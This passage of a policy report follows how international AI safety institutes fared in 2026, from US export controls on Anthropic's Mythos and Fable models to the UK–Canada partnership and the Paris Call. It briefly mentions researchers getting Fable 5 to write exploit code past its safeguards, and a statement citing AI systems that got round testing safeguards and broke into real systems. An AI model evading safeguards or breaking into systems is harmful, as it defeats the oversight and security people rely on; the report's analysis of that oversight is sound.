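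Going through the finance ministry made practical sense because Katayama supervised the banks most at risk and already had business with Bessent, who had influence in Washington. But Japan gained a tool for finding flaws in its own systems, which is different from the early access an institute needs to judge whether a model is safe to release.

### The voluntary framework of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework that developers could join voluntarily. The framework was to work in three steps:

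1. A developer asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of hacking ability.
2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

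The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The American government would therefore see a model before any foreign partner and would help decide which partners saw it next. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this a "preview of the preview" and objects more to the secrecy of the threshold than to the access. It contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Act, which publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to request documents and evaluate models. Publishing the hacking test would tell attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous, but keeping the threshold classified prevents allied institutes that cannot see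 it from checking whether they agree with the American verdict.

The order also gave the US centre a minor role. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA would lead the design, and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, would be one of several officials they consulted. BGR reports that the May draft lacked even this role. The centre is the natural partner of institutes abroad, but under the order other parts of the American government would make the decisions those institutes care about.

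### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was open to the public. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

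Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that all eight it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, foreign attackers could already get everything the controls withheld. But the government did not publish the letter or its reasons, so outsiders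 have had only Anthropic's account of the evidence.

The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that certain exports need a licence. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented, and contrasts it with the administration's decision in May 2025 to rescind President Biden's AI export rule, which the administration said would have stifled innovation.

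In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found the legal argument novel in three respects. It said that the department had previously tried to control model weights, but not a model as such. American law defines controlled technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not identify one.

The department also treated remote access as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions to a server and receives answers, but doesn't receive the model's weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software this way was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

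The letter relied partly on a rule against helping military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners worldwide. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The argument about remote access matters most to safety institutes because they usually test closed models remotely. If a British researcher who logs in to an unreleased American model is receiving an export, the Commerce Department can require a licence for the test. Neither the 2024 agreements between institutes nor the Technology Prosperity Deals contain an exemption.

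### Reopening, and what allies lost

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the companies and agencies chosen were American. The same day, OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners.

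The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was then available again only to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. The effect differed by user:

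| User | After 12 June | On 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| General public, in any country | Lost Fable 5 | Regained Fable 5 |
| Selected US operators of critical infrastructure | Regained Mythos 5 from 26 June | Kept Mythos 5 |
| Foreign partners in Glasswing | No Mythos 5; some early users kept the older Mythos Preview | Still waiting for Mythos 5 |

The directive did not cover Mythos Preview, and The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some early users kept it throughout. By contrast, heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that the EU negotiated for weeks, received an offer of access in early June and lost it within days. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those affected. It is unclear whether the Japanese banks lost any access, because theirs had begun with the older model.

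Chatham House counts foreign safety institutes among those shut out and argues that excluding them weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis such as an AI-enabled financial crash. The institutes lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks, and the UK institute had finished its tests before the launch. But the controls stopped foreign researchers from examining the model during a dispute over whether its safeguards had failed. An independent finding from London or Tokyo would have been useful to both sides.

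Allies had no reliable way to appeal. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly asked for an exemption, which American officials refused (Miller, 2026, *Keir Starmer's Push for UK Access to Advanced AI Models*). At the G7 summit in Evian, France, officials discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the strongest models. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies there, but RUSI says the meeting reached no conclusion and did not address the directive. Researchers at the University of Surrey concluded that mid-sized countries should negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts.

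### The US centre's small part in the decision

The Commerce Department's own experts at the US centre apparently tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and the centre's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer reports that these evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision, which it says came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Bessent had also promised Mythos to Japan, so his help suggests that Tokyo had chosen a useful contact.

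The centre's role grew once the government was looking for a resolution. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. The centre had not published that judgement, but if it held the same view of the original safeguards before 12 June, the administration overrode its own testers' assessment.

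Transformer found that the developers' published reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the UK institute and none discovered by the American centre. The centre may have passed findings to the companies privately, but a foreign government reading these reports will learn more from the British tests than from the American ones, although the companies are American.

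### Japan's law, Basic Plan and stronger institute

Japan responded by giving its own institute a larger role. The legal basis is the AI Act of 2025, which promotes AI research and use. Unlike the EU law of the same name, it relies mainly on voluntary action by companies and citizens. It requires the government to draw up a Basic Plan. The first plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, included doubling J-AISI's staff. The government published a revised draft on 19 June 2026, and the cabinet adopted the revision on 14 July, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*.

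A revision after only six months was a response to models that could find and exploit unknown flaws, as Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) explains. The draft, in Japan's Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), promises to "fundamentally strengthen" J-AISI, by hiring technical experts and building the computer environments that evaluations need. The institute is to:

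- evaluate high-performance models to help prevent threats to national security, including by measuring their hacking ability;
- collect and share international information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents;
- develop ways to trace and control AI systems, and to share information in a crisis;
- help write guidelines and international standards, including for AI agents.

The government also wants a mechanism that feeds J-AISI's results into the rules and operations of other ministries. This would address the weakness that the Mythos episode exposed in Washington, where the testers' results seem to have had little influence. The plan leaves open what a ministry must do if J-AISI finds a serious problem.

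Most of this work depends on access to foreign models, since Japan has few frontier models. The revised plan therefore includes cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers to strengthen the institute, but it does not specify how Japan would secure access to models before release. Slides on the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) website list ¥380 million for J-AISI from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. According to the slides, the UK institute has privileged access to the leading models and a target of 300 staff, whereas doubling J-AISI would bring it to about 60 people.

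The plan also aims to make Japan less dependent on any one supplier. It seeks "strategic autonomy", the ability to keep Japan's AI running if a supplier cuts it off, and "strategic indispensability", the ability to make things that other countries cannot do without. For autonomy, the government wants Japanese control of computing power, data and applications in areas such as defence and critical infrastructure. The government's own AI platform, open to 180,000 officials, is meant to let them choose among models. For indispensability, the plan relies on Japan's strength in semiconductors, manufacturing equipment and materials, and on data from its factories and hospitals.

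These are economic security aims, and J-AISI now has a role in them because a government can switch suppliers safely only if someone can test the alternatives. The draft came out a week after the export controls, but a plan covering this many ministries must have been in preparation for longer. Japan's concern extends beyond the United States, since the government speaks of avoiding excessive dependence on any country or company. It still intends to work with the American and British institutes through the Network.

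Other allies drew similar conclusions. RUSI notes that the European Commission announced measures to support European AI tools and computing infrastructure, and that British defence companies joined a group planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Such projects will take years and may never match the leading American models. In the meantime, countries that want to avoid American controls may turn to Chinese open-weight models, and RUSI thinks the restrictions encourage this.

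### Can a skilled institute earn access?

Sceptics argue that an institute outside the United States has access to an unreleased model only while the company is willing to share it and Washington does not object. The events of 2026 support both parts of this claim. Anthropic chose who joined Glasswing. In September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute pre-release access, though similar American organisations had it. Later that month the White House asked leading developers to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

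In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that any British strategy relying on Britain's AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". He reasons that the United States has less reason to give other governments early access to its models because it increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

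Defenders of the institute reply that companies give access to testers who are useful to them. The British record supports this. The institute evaluated Mythos Preview in April, helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and found faults that the developers acknowledged in print. Britain had no statutory power to demand any of this, and J-AISI, with a fraction of the staff, had no comparable role. The White House's quick reversal of its September request also suggests that the British tests had supporters in Washington, or at least that blocking them had drawbacks.

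An institute's technical skill gives companies a reason to offer it access to their models, but it does not bind the American government. Britain received no exemption on 12 June despite its institute's work on Fable 5, and the institute's agreements with developers could not overrule a White House request in September. Japan had little testing expertise, but it obtained Mythos for its banks because Bessent was willing to help. Political backing can get a country a model to use, but its institute needs technical skill to be worth consulting about whether the model is dangerous.

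Legal power would help an institute more against a reluctant company than against the US government. The EU's AI Office has such power under the AI Act, but the EU still lost access in June. A company facing both a European demand and an American export ban would have to break one side's rules or withdraw its product. An access agreement between governments would address the American ban directly, but only if it were firmer than the Technology Prosperity Deals. Japan, South Korea and Britain had all signed one, and none was exempt from the June controls.

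J-AISI can download and test open-weight models without permission as soon as it has the staff and computers. By a British estimate, these models trail the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long a government without early access would have to wait to test models with similar hacking ability.

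## August to December 2026: the US centre and the new partnerships

The export controls of June 2026 showed American allies that having a skilled national institute did not guarantee access to American models. Between September and December, several allies made new agreements on AI safety with one another or proposed larger ones. The US centre played no visible part in these agreements. It lacked a permanent director, published little, and worked under a president who rejected international control of AI.

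### The US centre under its third name

When Chris Fall resigned in July, the Commerce Department made Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, acting head of the centre as well. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Raman had already spent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job. The job was still vacant on 8 November, according to an Associated Press story that Broadband Breakfast ran as *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

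The centre's October name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), reflects an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September. The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most documents that are not laws. For now, the new term has the existing legal definition of AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, so the renaming does not by itself change what the centre tests.

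The AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is broadly right, although the centre released its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July.

The White House had already left the centre out of Gold Eagle, an initiative it launched in July to coordinate how federal agencies report software vulnerabilities that involve AI. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the Commerce Department was taking part without the centre, although testing models for hacking ability is one of the centre's main jobs.

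### The Super Intelligence Force

Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's AI policy, and put Clayton in charge. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four works in the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

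The group has 120 days to examine the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due in early February 2027. The group will also review how the government learns of AI-related hacks and other incidents. Its main purpose is competitive, since Trump told it to ensure America keeps its lead, and Clayton said in an interview that "the risk of not being first is high".

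Trump had also agreed a voluntary safety pact with the leading AI companies and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". The AP found that his administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept to the pact. The centre could do some of this, because it already has testing agreements with the main developers. But the companies are also promoting private evaluation firms, whose access they can limit. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked what role government testing has if companies test themselves or hire their own testers.

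One possible answer is that governments can work on tests that have no accepted method yet. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Berkeley, told the AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Older tests check, for example, whether an agent booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake it made along the way. The Network's July guide does not cover agents, so a centre with experienced testers and the authority to publish could contribute a great deal to testing them.

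### What the centre costs

Published figures for the centre's budget differ because they count different things. Congress gives it $10 million a year, the same as in 2024. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

Comparisons with Britain vary for the same reason. The AP counted only the $10 million and concluded that the centre had about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer included the loan, for a total of $15 million, and put the UK institute's funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year, several times the yearly average of Britain's original commitment of £100 million until 2030. The UK institute has more than three times as many staff as the centre, but the funding gap is larger, so it also has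 more money per person.

### Influence against independence

The AP reported, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP did not name the office, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Supporters of the arrangement argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision in June to restrict Anthropic's models, which supports their case, since staff who report to the White House have a better chance of being heard there.

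Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress findings, even on biological weapons, to please the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, sees the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief as signs of a wider shift. In his view, treating model safety as a national security matter provides a justification for secrecy and executive discretion, and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

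The British case suggests that closeness to the head of government is not the main problem. The UK institute sits in the Cabinet Office, and in July its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Yet developers have included its findings in their own reports, and in November the prime minister asked it to publish a letter warning him about the risks of AI. The US arrangement is informal and the centre publishes little, so officials could ignore a result without anyone outside the government knowing it existed. The public would learn more if the centre could publish again than if it moved further from the White House.

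### Bills to fix the centre's role in law

The executive branch created the centre, and no law sets out its duties, so the White House could remove a director after four days and stop the centre's reports without consulting Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making the centre a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

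Transformer described two proposals for the centre in July. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in late June, would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed at that stage. The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and needs more powers. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the energy, defence or state department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with testing for danger.

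The Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee private auditors. Every frontier developer would have to hire one but could ignore its advice. The draft stalled in 2026 because most Democrats thought its clause overriding state AI laws was too broad.

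The smaller bill would protect the centre from abolition and help it recruit, but Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, expects that the centre would do roughly the same work as now, a little better. Giving the centre a legal basis would not oblige the White House or the companies to act on its results. The larger draft would give it some authority over auditors, but the audits would still have limited force. If neither proposal passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

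### September: Canada's meeting and the Call for Control

Canada was the most active country in September's diplomacy. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September, after Prime Minister Mark Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. On 20 September Carney, with President Macron of France beside him, urged the United States, China and France to join Canada in regulating AI (Yeni Şafak, *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*).

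The next day, governments launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) described what was apparently the same text as a statement by 20 countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards and broken into real systems. They proposed that UN members explore creating an international institution to set standards, make verification possible, and convene governments when models pass certain capability levels. This would be a new body, since the Network compares test methods and has no verification powers.

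On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Solomon suggested that Canada was working alongside its partners rather than leading them, and emphasised Canada's domestic rules and $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's research on safer AI.

Britain made a defence agreement with the United States that week. The British defence ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office will work together on AI and autonomous systems, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA*. The announcement gave the institutes no role. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, a Reuters story, noted that Anthropic had reportedly just withheld its latest model from the UK institute. The defence agreement was unlikely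 to get the institute access to the model.

### October: two pairs of institutes and the G7

On 8 and 9 October the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 researchers and engineers. Until then, J-AISI's work with foreign partners had consisted mainly of multinational meetings and agreements with American developers. It signed memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and with OpenAI in May 2026, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

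On the first day, the Korean team presented its policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese team described trials in health care and robotics. On the second day, which covered methods, J-AISI explained JAI-Trust, a project to build Japanese tests of generative AI in eight areas, including bias, disinformation, jailbreaking, information leaks and agents. The Korean team explained how it red-teams models that handle images or sound as well as text, which J-AISI's red-teaming guide does not describe in detail. Both teams also discussed testing across languages and cultures, where automated judges had proved unreliable in the Network's joint exercises.

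By then, J-AISI had begun running its own tests of models' hacking ability, as called for in Japan's revised AI plan. On a 16-point test of writing attack code, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 5.22, and the institute judged that the ability of open-weight models was limited. The result shows that J-AISI can now make some of its own judgements about foreign models, at least when it has access to them.

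Britain and Canada signed a more formal agreement. On 13 October they renewed a partnership that dated from May 2024, when ministers had announced their intent to deepen links between the two institutes, according to ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- **Standards.** The governments will develop interoperable standards so that each can recognise the other's security practices, and choose priorities for common international standards.
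- **Information sharing.** They will exchange more information on AI security, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and share lessons on making their societies more resilient.
- **Technical cooperation.** They will set up regular exchanges on the abilities of frontier models, new risks and test methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its channels give institutes a practical way to share dangerous findings without leaking them, which the Network had not settled how to do. But they are closed to Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the EU's AI Office, which make up most of the Network. Canada stands to gain the most from coordinated evaluations, because its institute seems not to have run a model in any of the Network's joint exercises.

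The G7's digital and technology ministers met online on 20 October, for the first time since May. They discussed how to share information and respond quickly when attackers use advanced AI. Japan had reason to press the subject, since many people blamed AI for a sharp rise in break-ins at Japanese companies. The ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. The agreement on methods was weak, given that the G7's own code of conduct had asked developers to test for such risks three years earlier.

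### November: the Paris Call

On 9 November Macron chaired a meeting of about 50 people, some in Paris and some online. They included the leaders of Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and five other countries, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The list of participants included no official EU representative, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan pointed out, although the EU's AI Office enforces the most detailed rules on frontier models.

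The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, drawing on the Network's work. The evaluations would focus on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also promised early warnings of serious incidents and agreed to study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

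Developers that signed agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, to disclose the models' known limits and risks, and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists the ten companies that signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The United Kingdom, which coordinates the Network, took part in the meeting but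 did not sign.

The declaration is not binding. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* (Global News), Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he agreed with all of it but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. The public repository would be the easiest commitment to check, since anyone could see whether companies had filled it. It would also force the Network's members to settle the format of reports and the number of attempts a model gets, which they have left open.

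### Japan declines to sign and plans its own summit

On 10 November Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that Japan had not signed the declaration, that it was still considering its response, and that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII and the Egyptian outlet El Balad. Global News wrongly named Japan among the countries that endorsed the declaration.

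Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had taken part online, said that the misuse of frontier AI in cyberattacks and the loss of control over it were new security challenges with cross-border effects. She also said that there were various ways to make AI safe, including different forms of oversight, and that governments should discuss them further with innovation in mind. She promised to urge other countries to make effective use of the Hiroshima AI Process, and to draw on J-AISI's knowledge in cooperating on risk assessment and information sharing. Japan would also host an AI summit soon, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026).

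Japan's caution is consistent with the three years it has spent building support for voluntary rules that each government can apply in its own way. A French declaration with its own evaluation framework could compete with those rules. Takaichi placed the planned summit within Japan's strategy for a free and open Indo-Pacific, which would give Tokyo more say over the agenda than it had in Paris. J-AISI may still help build the Paris framework, because it belongs to the Network whose work the signatories intend to use.

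In autumn 2026 the leaders of Japan and ASEAN welcomed a new partnership for sharing information and good practice on AI safety, according to the Russian site 72news.ru, which relayed a Kyodo report. At the same time they agreed to cooperate on protecting supplies of critical minerals, which worry Japan because China has restricted exports of rare earths. The AI partnership is therefore part of a discussion about economic security. J-AISI and Singapore's institute are the obvious bodies to carry it out, since Japan and Singapore already plan to compare the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's AI guide, but the report did not mention a role for either.

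### China outside the Network

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but does not belong to the Network or to the Friends Group of the Hiroshima process. It has preferred to work through the UN, where it has more allies. Tensions with Washington made closer involvement less likely in 2026. Brookings, a Washington think tank, titled its guide to that year's meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). By July the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of distilling American models (training new models on their answers). It was also looking for ways to restrict open Chinese models.

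The Network's members therefore study Chinese models without Chinese colleagues. They can test open-weight models this way, but they cannot exchange warnings with China through the Network. If the UK institute found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese model, it would have no Chinese counterpart in the Network to call, and the same problem would arise if Chinese researchers found one in an American model. Fort had argued in 2024 that incident response was the best subject for a shared standard with China. The G7 ministers and the Paris signatories both took up incident reporting in autumn 2026, but China was not part of either agreement.

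### Britain's plans for the G20

The G20, a group of large economies, includes the United States and China. Britain takes over its presidency from the United States at the Miami summit in December 2026 and will host the next summit in Manchester in November 2027. On 9 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Macron's meeting that AI would be at the top of the agenda and offered the UK institute's expertise, according to the British government's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026).

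Burnham gave details to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a planned "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four principles. People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of criminals. The UK institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. Burnham also offered the institute's help to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies.

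The institute supplied his main argument in a letter to him. It wrote that AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models had brought systems that improve themselves without human involvement much closer. It was "highly uncertain", but thought AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, according to *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, a Reuters report carried by Head Topics. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

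The compact will need the consent of governments that want very different things. The Greek site Enikos, summarising a Politico analysis, described a British government caught between an American administration that resists international regulation and AI companies whose warnings are increasingly grim. One official spoke of something close to a "coalition of the willing". Burnham will probably avoid a public push in Miami and begin with private talks. A coalition without the United States and China would be easier to assemble, but the Paris Call already has that kind of membership, and most of the strongest models come from those two countries.

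### Which agreements give the institutes work

An agreement gives an institute a task if it specifies who must act and what they must produce or exchange. Most of the autumn's texts do not specify both.

| Agreement or plan | Work for the institutes | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, September | None announced; governments would explore a new international body | Proposal |
| UK–US defence partnership, September | None; defence bodies carry it out | — |
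| Japan–South Korea workshop, October | Compared test methods over two days | Done, with no published plan for a next step |
| UK–Canada partnership, October | Regular exchanges on models, risks and methods; possibly joint tests and staff exchanges | Promised, without dates or a budget |
| G7 ministers' meeting, October | None announced; ministers would consider common risk assessment | Agreement to consider |
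| Paris Call, November | The Network's work serves as a basis for common evaluations | Non-binding; two of the Network's ten members signed as states |
| ASEAN–Japan partnership, autumn | None reported | Leaders welcomed it |
| UK plan for the G20, November | The UK institute publishes draft standards | Due before the Miami summit |

The UK–Canada partnership is the only new agreement between governments that gives clear work to particular institutes, and the two governments promised only to explore joint tests. The most precise task is one that a government gave its own institute. Britain can publish draft standards without other governments' permission, but it will need those governments to adopt them.

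The Paris Call gives the Network a role that most of its members' governments have not endorsed. The role could still be useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that signed, and a common framework would give the Network's guide its first real users among frontier developers. But Canada and France cannot commit the other eight members, and the United States could object to making a group for comparing methods the basis of an international safety scheme.

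The ministry that issued each text also matters. The Cabinet Office, which houses the UK institute, announced the Canadian partnership, and the exchanges it listed seem like work that testers would want to do. Leaders' declarations and the Technology Prosperity Deals came from offices that do not run the institutes. The Japanese and South Korean institutes held their workshop without a leaders' text, and their engineers learned more about each other's methods.
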